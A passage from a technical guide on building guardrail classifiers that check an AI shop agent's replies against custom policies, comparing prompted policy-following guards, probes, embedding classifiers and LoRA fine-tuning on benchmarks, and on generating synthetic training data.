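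According to Willner, CoPE has 9 billion parameters, matches GPT-4o's accuracy, and takes under 200 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card. In his example, a guard against requests to undress real people in photos took about an hour to set up using real posts from X. He had not tested it on a second set of posts and expected somewhat lower accuracy there. He also concedes that a rule like "this feels creepy" may be too subjective for the method.

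*DynaGuard* (2025) describes a guard model trained on a mix of ordinary safety data and DynaBench, a collection of conversations with custom rules. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, in which it generates several answers to the same case and training favours those that score above the group's average. DynaGuard can explain a violation so that the agent can rewrite its reply.

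OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. The model's information page, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, lists two sizes and says the larger fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, while GPT-5 scored 43.2%. It also reports that OpenAI admits classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks, but a shop with 20 examples does not have that option.

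### Whether the verdict depends on the written rule

If the shop deletes a rule, a guard that follows the policy should stop enforcing it, and one that keeps flagging is overreaching. *LPG* tested this by taking conversations that violated a rule, removing only that rule from the policy, and counting how often the verdict correctly changed to safe. The verdict changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general model, and in 82% when that model reasoned first. It changed in 36% for the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard, a specialised guard.

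They also reordered the rules, which doesn't change their meaning. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. The small general model kept its accuracy when it reasoned (77.3% before, 77.7% after), although some individual verdicts changed. An operator can repeat both tests with its own policy and a few dozen cases.

The researchers built Latent Policy Guardrail, or LPG, in response. It works out what the user is after and which clauses are relevant, then gives a verdict that names the violated clause, such as "unsafe, policy 3". Writing out the reasoning for the first two stages is slow, so the model carries them out in ten internal vectors and writes only the verdict. During training, it learns to match the internal state of a teacher, a version of the model that reasons in writing, at the point where the verdict begins. Without this step, accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. The 40,000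 training records use varied policy lists so that the guard can't rely on a rule's wording or position.

LPG takes about 0.75 seconds per case, against 8.4 seconds for the small general model with written reasoning. It scored 96.9% on a benchmark similar to part of its training data. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, it scored 72.2%, about the same as the larger DynaGuard's 71.8%, so the benefit of the training against shortcuts was speed and a smaller model more than accuracy. On the web-agent records of Wen and colleagues, which were new to LPG, its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here out of 100) was 77.9, against 87.8 for GPT-4o, a general model given the same rules.

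### AdaGuard and its counterfactuals

Two research groups published unrelated guards named AdaGuard in the autumn of 2026. The one by Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), at China's National University of Defense Technology and Fudan University, checks the record of an agent's actions and lists every rule the agent broke. Their main idea is in the training data, which has 10,939 examples with policies of 1 to 100 rules.

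A policy counterfactual changes the policy but keeps the record of actions. For example, a support agent's $180 refund without approval is compliant if approval starts above $200 and violating if it starts above $150. A behavioural counterfactual changes the record under the same policy, so that the agent refunds $450 with an approval on file, refunds it without one, or declines to make the refund. The wording of a rule can affect the label, because a failed refund call breaks a rule against attempting unapproved refunds but not a rule against completing them. Feng and colleagues also shuffle and renumber rules and add relevant rules that the agent did not break, updating the labels to match.

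Reinforcement learning then rewards complete lists of violated rules. If the agent broke rules 2 and 5, the answer "2, 5" scores 1, "2" alone scores about 0.33, "2, 5, 7" scores 0.5, and reporting no violation scores −0.5. This stage changed accuracy on the group's own test only slightly, from 88.4% to 89.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 89.9% to 89.3% for the 4-billion-parameter one. Feng and colleagues did not separately test the effect of the counterfactuals.

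The table gives recall and FPR, which measures over-blocking, from their comparison with other models on their own test, AdaptiveSafety, and on DynaBench. The FPRs are calculated from the published precision, recall and case counts.

| | AdaptiveSafety: recall | AdaptiveSafety: FPR | DynaBench: recall | DynaBench: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 8B | 82.2% | 3.2% | 74.9% | 21.4% |
| DynaGuard, 8B | 73.0% | 44.8% | 68.9% | 9.1% |
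| GPT-5.2, prompted | 93.8% | 41.6% | 74.9% | 9.1% |

Each specialised guard has a fairly low FPR on the test that resembles its training data and an FPR several times higher on the other. GPT-5.2, which had no guard training from either group, matched DynaGuard's FPR on DynaBench but wrongly flagged four in ten compliant cases on AdaptiveSafety. The labels may explain part of this. Feng and colleagues made their training and test cases by the same process, so AdaGuard could have learned how that process applies a rule. An operator's policy will not exactly resemble either collection, so a published FPR is a poor guide to the one the operator will get.

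### Capital One's AdaGuard and the price of reasoning

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from the bank Capital One, addresses delay with a guard that judges user messages against a list of rules and decides for each rule whether to reason in writing before giving a verdict. The "counterfactual" in its training is a second verdict made without reasoning, not a changed policy. The trainer obtains one whenever the model chooses to reason about a rule. It then adds 1.5 to the model's reward if reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and subtracts 1.25 if reasoning made a right one wrong. By the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used on and changed about 17% from right to wrong.

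Kazemi Rad and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter version on policies from categories they kept out of training. F1 here is an average over violating and compliant cases.

| | F1 on unseen policies | Seconds per message |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, never reasons | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, always reasons | 88.2 | 11.6 |
| AdaGuard, decides for each rule | 88.2 | 7.5 |
| DynaGuard, 8B, without reasoning | 79.6 | 2.3 |
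| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7 | 63.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B, no guard training | 88.8 | 3.9 |

Selective reasoning took about a third less time and scored the same. But Gemma 4, a general model given the rules in its prompt, was slightly more accurate and about twice as fast on the same hardware, though it used more memory. gpt-oss-safeguard was far slower at its highest reasoning effort than at its lowest, and scored nine points worse. An operator should therefore measure the effect of reasoning on its own cases before using it. The test policies came from the same synthetic process as the training data, and Kazemi Rad and colleagues say the next step is to test policies from real deployments.

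### SafePyramid

Most of these tests only require the model to judge whether a conversation breaks some rule in the policy. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, requires it to identify which rules the conversation breaks. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including fraud, privacy and defamation. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the policies contain 61,699 distinct rules in total.

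A policy at level 0 (L0) has about 16 rules, and the model can judge each one separately. Some rules concern what happened in the conversation, while others are only on the same topic.

At level 1 (L1), the policies average 29 rules, and some rules change the effect of others. An exception can waive a rule, as the shop's clause 4 does for clause 3. A conditional rule can prohibit an otherwise compliant reply. For example, the shop could forbid all comparisons once a customer mentions a lawsuit.

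Level 2 (L2) has 33 rules per policy, rewritten in a fictional framework with invented concepts. A model therefore can't rely on what it already knows about privacy or fraud and has to use the definitions in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten frontier models and five policy-conditioned guards. In the main test, the model reads the whole policy and lists the violated rules. Three of the guards can't produce such a list, so they also ran a per-rule test, in which the model judges one rule at a time and software combines the verdicts. The table gives the percentage of conversations for which the list was exactly right.

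| | Whole policy: L0 | L1 | L2 | One rule at a time: L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 12.5 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.8 | 30.1 | 10.6 | – | – | – |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 45.4 | 30.6 | 12.4 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 | 30.2 | 13.1 | – | – | – |
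| Hunyuan HY3 Preview | 39.2 | 31.9 | 11.1 | – | – | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 51.9 | 24.8 | 10.7 | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.7 | 20.3 | 6.1 | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
| FlexGuard, 8B | – | – | – | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard, 8B | – | – | – | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
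| ShieldLM, 14B | – | – | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Judging one rule at a time helped the guards most. On a score that also credits nearly correct lists, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard rose from 23.6% to 52.4%, averaged over the levels, and the smaller one from 22.5% to 44.5%. GPT-5.5 rose only from 54.2% to 55.5%, and on the exact score it did worse at L0. The guards can apply a single rule fairly well but do worse when given a long policy all at once. Part of the gain comes from the benchmark organising the relevant policy context for each rule in advance. An operator would have to link its own exceptions to the rules they modify and pay for one model call per rule.

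The models judge single rules better than their exact scores suggest. Zhang and colleagues also report the number of wrong verdicts as a share of all the rules that either the model or the answer key lists as violated. For GPT-5.5 this was 10.3% at L0, 15.3% at L1 and 30.8% at L2. A conversation violates between five and seven rules on average, so GPT-5.5 misjudged roughly 4% of individual rules at L0 and L1, and between 6% and 9% at L2. Its exact score seems to fall from L0 to L1 mainly because a longer policy gives it more chances to make a mistake. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, had trouble with exceptions and conditions, and its error rate per rule rose from 6–8% at L0 to 11–24% at L1.

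At L0, the models' typical mistake was to match a keyword without checking who made the claim or whether the speaker denied it. GPT-5.5, for instance, sometimes decided that a chatbot endorsed something it had only attributed to someone else or denied. A shop's guard with this fault would flag "I can't agree that Brand X jars are junk". At L1, models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out.

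More computation helped with the complicated policies. Compared with low reasoning effort, the highest effort raised GPT-5.5's lenient score by 5.5 points at L1 and 14.5 at L2, but made little difference at L0. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside a coding-agent program, which lets a model work in steps and check itself, raised its average from 55.2% to 60.4% on a sample of 900 cases.

SafePyramid can't estimate an FPR for ordinary traffic, since its conversations typically break several rules at once. Its scores also leave out cases a model refused to judge (7.9% for GPT-5.5), but an operator has to decide whether a refusal blocks the reply or lets it through. Language models wrote the conversations, the policies and the labels. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they sampled, but nobody measured how people would score on the same task. If even 1% of the rule labels were wrong, a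 perfect model would get an exact score of only about 72% on a 33-rule policy.

### When prompting is enough

Prompting suits a shop whose rule is still changing. In the rule's first weeks, the managers may reword clause 4 several times. A prompted guard applies each new version at once, while a policy-specific guard would need new labels and more training. Prompting also suits a shop with low traffic. At 500 replies a day and 8 seconds each, about the speed of gpt-oss-safeguard at low effort in Capital One's test, the checks take a little over an hour of processing a day. Customers who write by email won't notice an 8-second wait, but those in a live chat probably will.

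At 100,000 checks a day, the same guard would need about 225 hours of processing daily, so ten copies of that set-up would have to run around the clock if each handled one case at a time. TechInformed reports that OpenAI recommends pairing lightweight filters with selective calls to the reasoning model. The combined guard can't catch a violation that the filter lets through, so a list of competitors' names wouldn't work as the shop's filter. A small trained classifier could do better, if the shop can collect the labels for it.

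Long policies with many exceptions don't work well in a single prompt, especially with a small model. The shop should put the competitor rule and its exceptions in their own prompt and leave the refund limit to code. If the shop needs a false positive rate near 0.1%, it also needs labelled traffic to measure that rate, whether it prompts a model or trains a guard.

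## Training a small classifier on tens or hundreds of labelled examples

A shop that checks 100,000 replies a day, or answers customers in a live chat, may find a prompted guard too slow or too expensive. According to *BARRED* (2026), a paper on guards for custom policies, guards that read the policy at run time are also less accurate than guards trained for one task. The shop can train its own guard for its policy in three common ways. Each starts from a model that someone else has trained on a very large amount of text, so the shop needs its few labels only to teach the model the rule.

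### Logistic regression on text embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers of fixed length, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large returns 3,072 numbers. The shop can build a guard on top of it in four steps:

1. Send each labelled reply to the embedding model, along with the customer's message, and store the list of numbers as *x*. The embedding model is frozen, which means that training doesn't change it.
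2. Turn *x* into a probability that the reply is violating, *p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*). Here *w* holds one weight for each number in *x*, *b* is a constant, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Find the *w* and *b* that minimise the loss *L* = −(1/*n*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*w*‖², where *y* is 1 for a violating reply and 0 for a compliant one. The sum is the cross-entropy. A violating reply adds 0.11 to it if the classifier gives *p* = 0.9, and 2.30 if the classifier gives *p* = 0.1. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.
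4. Embed each new reply, compute *p*, and flag the reply if *p* is above the threshold.

This method trains 3,073 parameters. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version that Singapore's government uses to moderate text in the local mix of languages. It is a small neural network with 0.85 million trainable parameters that uses the same embeddings and was trained with cross-entropy on 26,207 texts. Three language models labelled the texts, after being compared with six human annotators.

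In an early test on about 31,000 sentences of Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), this design scored an F1 of 0.83 on the team's own test set, and a fine-tuned LlamaGuard 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.82. LlamaGuard did better on a separate Singlish benchmark, with 0.90 against 0.86. The small network trained in 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, while LlamaGuard took 16 hours on a data-centre graphics card.

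The choice of embedding model mattered far more than that. On the same benchmark, F1 ranged from 0.45 to 0.88 across six embedding models with the same classifier. An operator can compare embedding models on the labels it already has before paying for more.

### A linear probe on a model's activations

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of one). A linear probe is a logistic regression that takes these activations as its *x*. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), from Anthropic and the University of Washington, compares a small and a large linear probe.

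For the small probe, they ran each text through a frozen language model and recorded one layer's activations at the last token. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, that is 3,584 numbers. They rescaled each number by its spread across the training examples and fitted the same penalised loss as above, trying several layers and eight penalty strengths.

The large probe comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It reads every layer at every token. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so the probe has 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 weights. It gives each token a score and averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens. If *z*ₜ is the average for window *t* and ℓₜ is that window's cross-entropy, the loss for a text is

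*L* = Σₜ *a*ₜ ℓₜ, with *a*ₜ = e^*z*ₜ / Σₛ e^*z*ₛ.

The weights *a*ₜ make the highest-scoring windows count most. This helps when a long reply contains one jibe, because the label covers the whole reply and most of its windows contain nothing wrong. This kind of guard can also score a reply while the agent is still writing it.

A probe adds almost no compute if the agent's model already computes the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that an all-layer probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than a small separate classifier. But companies that sell access to their models over the internet don't normally expose activations. To use a probe, a shop whose agent runs on such a model would have to run an open model alongside it and pay for that model to process every reply.

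### Low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the language model itself. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how much of it can change:

1. Put the reply into a prompt that ends with a question, such as "Does this reply break the competitor rule? Answer yes or no."
2. Freeze the model's weights. Beside each selected weight matrix *W*, add the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, *B* is 4,096 × *r* and *A* is *r* × 4,096, where the rank *r* is a small number. *B* starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged.
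3. Adjust only *A* and *B* to minimise *L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(correct answer), where *P* is the probability the model gives to the right word, "yes" or "no". With two possible answers, this is the same cross-entropy as before.
4. For a new reply, use the probability of "yes" as the score.

At rank 16, *A* and *B* together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. Adapting two matrices the size of *W* in each of 32 layers would mean training about 8.4 million numbers. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the games company Roblox used rank 16 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. However, Roblox's guard has to follow many different policies, and the company trained it on more than 384,000 policy instructions.

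### Why it helps to train fewer numbers

A linear classifier with *d* weights and a constant can fit any labels on up to *d* + 1 examples, unless the examples line up in a special way. With 3,072 weights and 20 replies, it would get every training reply right even if the managers had labelled them at random. A perfect score on the training set is therefore no evidence that the guard has learned the rule.

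Freezing the model and penalising large weights make it possible to learn from so few examples. The penalty favours differences that separate the two groups widely, and in a good embedding those are usually differences in meaning. LoRA adjusts millions of parameters and can change how the model represents the text, so there are many more ways to memorise 20 replies without learning the rule.

Extra capacity also helps little on some tasks. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a probe with 344,129 parameters reached an F1 of 87.8 out of 100, and a linear probe with 5,377 reached 86.9. Wu and Wei found that the better choice depends on the number of labels. On a test of whether a statement is true, using activations from a 32-billion-parameter model, the small probe was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the all-layer probe was better with more.

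### Google's classifiers from 80 examples

The idea that a small organisation could train its own guard in a day goes back to *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023). The Google team used prompt-tuning, a relative of LoRA that trains a few vectors placed in front of the input and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Ten vectors contain 40,960 trainable numbers for T5 XXL, which has 11 billion parameters, and 81,920 for PaLM 62B. The team trained on 10 to 2,000 randomly drawn examples, half of them policy violations, and averaged the results of three runs.

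One of the 15 tasks was to detect offensive messages that people had written to fool an earlier classifier. PaLM reached an F1 of 0.77 with 80 examples and 0.91 with 2,000. BERT, an older and much smaller model, had scored 0.67 after training on 24,000. T5 XXL, which is also smaller than PaLM, reached 0.91 with 2,000 examples but only 0.18 with 80, so 80 examples were enough only for PaLM.

The fairest comparison was with the same PaLM model without tuning, given up to 12 examples in its prompt. Tuning on 80 examples beat this prompted model on 12 of the 15 tasks, and tuning on 2,000 beat it on all 12 tasks that had that much data. The task closest to the shop's rule was probably spotting dismissive comments on a news site. On that task, the prompted model had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for tuning on 80 examples and 0.87 for tuning on 2,000. AUROC is the probability that a randomly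 chosen violating case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For most of the tasks, the figure of 80 also excludes the 500 labelled examples that Mozes and colleagues used to check each training run and choose the best version.

Google later turned the idea into a tutorial, *Agile Classifiers*, which fine-tunes its small open Gemma models with LoRA. On ETHOS, a collection of online comments labelled for hate speech, training on 200 examples gave an F1 of 0.80 and an AUROC of 0.78. With 800 examples, F1 rose to 0.84 and AUROC to 0.88.

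### Five examples of a new rule

Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, asked what to do when a new rule appears and the operator has seen only five examples of it. Their method borrows from older rules:

1. Fine-tune PaLM 62B on plenty of examples of the existing rules.
2. Take five random examples of the new rule.
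3. Search the existing rules' examples for the 100 most similar to those five, for instance by the words they share.
4. Prompt-tune the model on all 105 examples, which trains about 50,000 numbers.

They tested this on two datasets, each with five rules, and treated each rule in turn as the new one. On the dataset of toxic Wikipedia comments, the model without any examples of the new rule had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.78, depending on the rule. Prompt-tuning on the five examples alone raised it to 0.74–0.82, and adding the 100 similar examples raised it to 0.86–0.92.

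The labels in the other dataset are moral judgements on a five-point scale. F1 was between 0.17 and 0.31 without the new examples and barely changed with five. With the 100 similar examples it was between 0.36 and 0.38, compared with 0.53 for a classifier trained on the full data for all five rules. A hundred random examples from the older rules added almost nothing, so the gain came from the similarity search.

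Training 50,000 parameters on 105 examples of moral judgements gave an F1 score 2.5 to 9.7 points (out of 100) higher than training all 62 billion on the same examples.

The method needs older rules with many labelled examples, which a shop building its first guardrail doesn't have. A shop that already has labels for a rule about rude replies could use them to help train a classifier for disparaging replies, since the two kinds of reply share some wording.

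### Learning curves since 2025

Wu and Wei measured how probes improve over a much wider range, from 32 labels to a million, on 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built their own data from minimal pairs, like those in the shop's table, and tested each probe on 36,000 examples. Two of their six tasks are relevant to an operator's guard. In the general harm task, the probe classifies requests as harmful or harmless, and each harmful request has a near-identical harmless twin. In the policy violation task, the probe judges whether content breaks the one policy clause shown with it.

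The table compares their results for the all-layer probe with the earlier ones. An arrow means the result improved as the number of labels grew.

| Method | Labels | Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, PaLM 62B | 5 | Toxic comments, new rule | AUROC 0.76–0.83 | Balashankar and colleagues |
| Prompt-tuning, PaLM 62B | 5, plus 100 borrowed | Toxic comments, new rule | AUROC 0.86–0.92 | Balashankar and colleagues |
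| Prompt-tuning, T5 XXL | 80 → 2,000 | Offensive messages | F1 0.18 → 0.91 | Mozes and colleagues |
| Prompt-tuning, PaLM 62B | 80 → 2,000 | Offensive messages | F1 0.77 → 0.91 | Mozes and colleagues |
| LoRA, Gemma | 200 → 800 | Hate speech (ETHOS) | F1 0.80 → 0.84 | Google |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-7B | 96 → 920 | General harm | AUROC 0.80 → 0.90 | Wu and Wei |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-72B | 120 → 790 | General harm | AUROC 0.90 → 0.95 | Wu and Wei |
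| Probe, Qwen2.5-7B | 2,600 → 220,000 | Policy violation | AUROC 0.80 → 0.90 | Wu and Wei |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-72B | 1,100 → 88,000 | Policy violation | AUROC 0.80 → 0.90 | Wu and Wei |
| Network on embeddings | about 31,000 | Harmful Singlish | F1 0.83 | Tan and colleagues |
| LoRA, LlamaGuard 3 8B | about 31,000 | Harmful Singlish | F1 0.82 | Tan and colleagues |

The 7-billion-parameter model needed 27 times as many labels to reach an AUROC of 0.80 on policy violation as on general harm. Models' original training data includes plenty of discussion of crime and violence, so a probe can learn to detect harm from a few examples. In the policy task, the same content appears once with a clause it breaks and once with a clause it doesn't, so the probe has to relate two texts. A guard for one fixed policy is easier to train because the clause never changes. But "disparages a competitor, unless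 clause 4 allows it" is a less familiar idea than "harmful", so the number of labels needed for the shop's rule is probably somewhere between those for the two tasks.

Wu and Wei also fitted a formula to these curves. Let *E* be the probe's error, which is 1 minus its AUROC, *N* the size of the model in billions of parameters, and *D* the number of labels. Then

*E* = *F* + (0.5 − *F*) × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*),

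where *F* is the error that remains however many labels there are, and *B* is a constant for the task and the family of models. With no labels the error is 0.5, which is guessing. For policy violation on the 7-billion-parameter model, *F* is about 0.09 and *B* is 2,388, so the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.54 with 100 labels, 0.72 with 1,000 and 0.87 with 10,000. These are rough figures, since the formula is off by about 0.04 on average for this task. The small probe may also need fewer labels. On the test of true statements, its *B* was about a tenth of the all-layer probe's.

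Frozen models have changed the most since 2023. On the same test of true statements, a Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters would need about 1,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, while a Qwen3.5 model of that size, from a family released in 2026, would need about 140. A shop with few labels and a choice of model should therefore try a newer or larger one before asking the managers for another thousand labels.

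Tests have also become harder, so older results look better than they were. Wu and Wei trained the all-layer probe on 14 public safety datasets, and on seven of them it reached an AUROC of 0.90 or more with only 32 labels. On the same datasets, a classifier that saw only which words and word pairs occurred in a text scored between 0.70 and 1.00. Some of the high scores from small training sets may therefore show only that the violating texts use different words from the other texts.

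### How a classifier learns "mentions a competitor"

The shop's rule can go wrong in the same way, and a toy version of logistic regression shows how. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers. The first is 3 if the reply names a rival and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the reply disparages a rival and 0 otherwise. Naming gets the bigger number because we assume a brand name changes a reply's wording and topic more than a change of tone does.

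The shop first trains the classifier on a small version of the skewed set that its managers avoided, with one insult that names Brand X and one reply about delivery. Weights that favour either number can separate the two groups. With the penalty, training selects the smallest weights that separate them, and the weight on naming is three times the other. The fourth column of the table shows the classifier's probabilities with weights of 2.4 and 0.8 and a constant of −4. The shop then adds the warranty comparison as a compliant example and "You're not wrong" as a violating one. The loss is now lowest when the weight on naming is exactly zero. The last column shows the probabilities for weights of the same overall size.

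| Reply | Numbers | Correct label | *p*, skewed set | *p*, with the added pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Brand X jars are junk." | 3, 1 | Violating | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday." | 0, 0 | Compliant | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| "Brand X's warranty is one year. Ours is two." | 3, 0 | Compliant | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| "You're not wrong." (to a customer who calls Brand X junk) | 0, 1 | Violating | 0.04 | 0.78 |

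The guard trained on the skewed set blocks the legitimate comparison with 96% confidence and lets through the insult that names no one. More replies of the same two kinds wouldn't help, because they never separate naming from disparaging. Two well-chosen labels fix both errors here, but they lower the classifier's confidence in every verdict because it now relies on a smaller difference between the replies. A real embedding has thousands of numbers, so a rule with several such confusions needs many more pairs of examples.

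Adding pairs doesn't remove every shortcut. Wu and Wei had Anthropic's Claude write pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and tracked which words appeared more often in one kind than the other. By the end, "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 13,896 more pairs than it did only in the harmless one. A round of editing cut the excess to 7,377, in a set of about 520,000 pairs. Shop managers who write their own violating replies will have similar habits, such as always insulting the same rival.

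Some shortcuts are harder to spot than a repeated word. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which probes trained to recognise true statements failed on negated ones. A shop can test for this with replies such as "I wouldn't say Brand X is unreliable". It can also list the tokens that most strongly activate its probe, as *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) does with the top 20 for each of its safety probes. If rivals' names fill the list, the probe has probably learned the wrong rule.

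### Unlucky samples and missing clauses

Small training sets also produce different guards depending on which examples they contain. Balashankar and colleagues compared random sets of five examples with sets chosen by how close the examples were to each other or to the older rules. For one rule, the random sets gave an average F1 of 0.32, and the four chosen sets gave between 0.09 and 0.20. Adding the 100 similar examples narrowed the range to between 0.33 and 0.38. Results vary much less with large training sets. *ExpGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for specialised fields, reports F1 scores between 0.850 and 0.857 on public tests across three training runs.

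Those three runs differed in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. For LoRA, the seed affects the starting values and the order of the examples. Penalised logistic regression has a single best solution for a given set of examples, so its results vary only with the sample and the choice of λ.

The managers can see how much the guard's errors depend on the training examples by training on nine of the shop's ten pairs, testing on the tenth, and repeating until every pair has been the test once. Both replies of a pair must stay on the same side of the split, as they do in Wu and Wei's data, because otherwise the classifier is tested on a sentence almost identical to one it learned with the opposite label. If the errors vary a lot from one set of training pairs to another, the guard's average score is a poor guide to how it will handle the next customer.

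The average misses other mistakes because the set has no examples of them. If 1 in 100 of the shop's replies involves a recall notice, a random sample of 100 replies contains none 37% of the time. The classifier isn't given the written policy, so it can't apply clause 4, which allows recall notices. It will classify them like the examples they most resemble, and a warning that Brand X's jars may shatter resembles an insult.

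Two of the shop's ten pairs, on the warranty and the recall, also depend on documents, so a classifier that receives only the message and the reply can't learn them. The shop could add the documents to the text it embeds, but then the classifier would have to relate two texts, as in the policy-violation task, which needed thousands of labels. Code or a prompted model is a better choice for those two checks.

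### What 10, 100 and 1,000 labels have supported

None of these studies trained a dependable guard from about ten labels alone. Balashankar and colleagues trained a good one with five labels, but they also had 100 borrowed examples and a model already trained on related rules. Ten labels are more useful in a prompt or as a check on whether the written rule is clear.

About 100 labels have been enough to rank cases fairly well when the violation is a familiar kind of harm and the frozen model is large. A probe on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached an AUROC of 0.90 on general harm with 120 labels, and prompt-tuning on 80 labels usually beat a prompt with a handful of examples. Google's ad-safety team chose its 250 to 450 training examples carefully, but its models still agreed with its experts much less than the experts agreed with each other. A guard this accurate could pick out replies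 for a slower guard or a person to check, as long as the shop accepts that it will miss some violations.

With about 1,000 labels, classifiers have reached F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.91 on hate speech and offensive messages, and a 7-billion-parameter model has reached an AUROC of 0.90 on general harm. This performance is still far from the shop's required false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. If the scores of violating and compliant cases follow bell curves of equal width, a guard with an AUROC of 0.90 catches about 30% of violations at an FPR of 1%, and about 10% at an FPR of 0.1%. Wu and Wei tested only near-misses, so a guard would do better on ordinary replies, but their results don't show by how much.

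A manager who labels one reply a minute needs about 17 hours to label 1,000, and a random 1,000 replies from the shop's traffic would contain about one violation. *BARRED* avoids most of this work by having language models write the training set from a written policy and a few unlabelled examples.

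## Generating training data from a handful of seed examples

Nobody seems to publish training data for a rule like the shop's second one. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) write in the IBM report *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* that it is hard, and may be impossible, to find a ready-made dataset that matches one company's policy on discussing competitors. The shop has 20 replies and access to a large model that can write a thousand more, but the generated replies tend to resemble each other, and some carry the wrong label.

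If the shop sends the same request to a model a thousand times, many of the answers will be variations on a few insults. One remedy is to delete near-copies. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, estimate how much two texts overlap (the pieces they share, divided by all the pieces in either) and filter out texts that overlap by more than 0.4. They also drop texts that nearly copy the human-written examples. Used unchanged, this filter would damage the shop's best data by deleting one half of a useful pair. "Does your lid fit a Brand X jar? Yes, it fits." and "Does your lid fit a Brand X jar? Yes, but Brand X jars break." share 9 of 14 distinct words, an overlap of 0.64, and the guard needs both examples for training. The filter should therefore compare each pair with other pairs, not the two texts within a pair. Another remedy is to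 generate the data with more models. *SingGuard-NSFA* used 74 open models, each of which wrote pairs of a risky case and a harmless look-alike.

Wrong labels are harder to spot. *BARRED* describes asking OpenAI's GPT-5-mini for a conversation that complies with a rule against disclosing the GPS coordinates of individual employees, with the suggestion that it use coordinates of landmarks. The model instead wrote a conversation in which the agent lists the coordinates of three technicians by name. A guard trained on that example would learn to allow the disclosures the rule forbids. Asking for more variety can make this worse. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a tension between varied outputs and accurate labels, and reports that optimising for variety alone is not enough.

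### How BARRED writes and checks one example

*BARRED* (April 2026) is the work of Arnon Mazza and Elad Levi at Plurai, a vendor. The few unlabelled examples it starts from, called seeds, show what the guard's input looks like. GPT-5-mini does all the writing and judging:

1. The model reads the rule and some of the seeds and lists dimensions, which are ways in which cases can differ that affect the verdict. For the competitor rule, one dimension might be who voices the criticism. The system removes dimensions that mean nearly the same thing.
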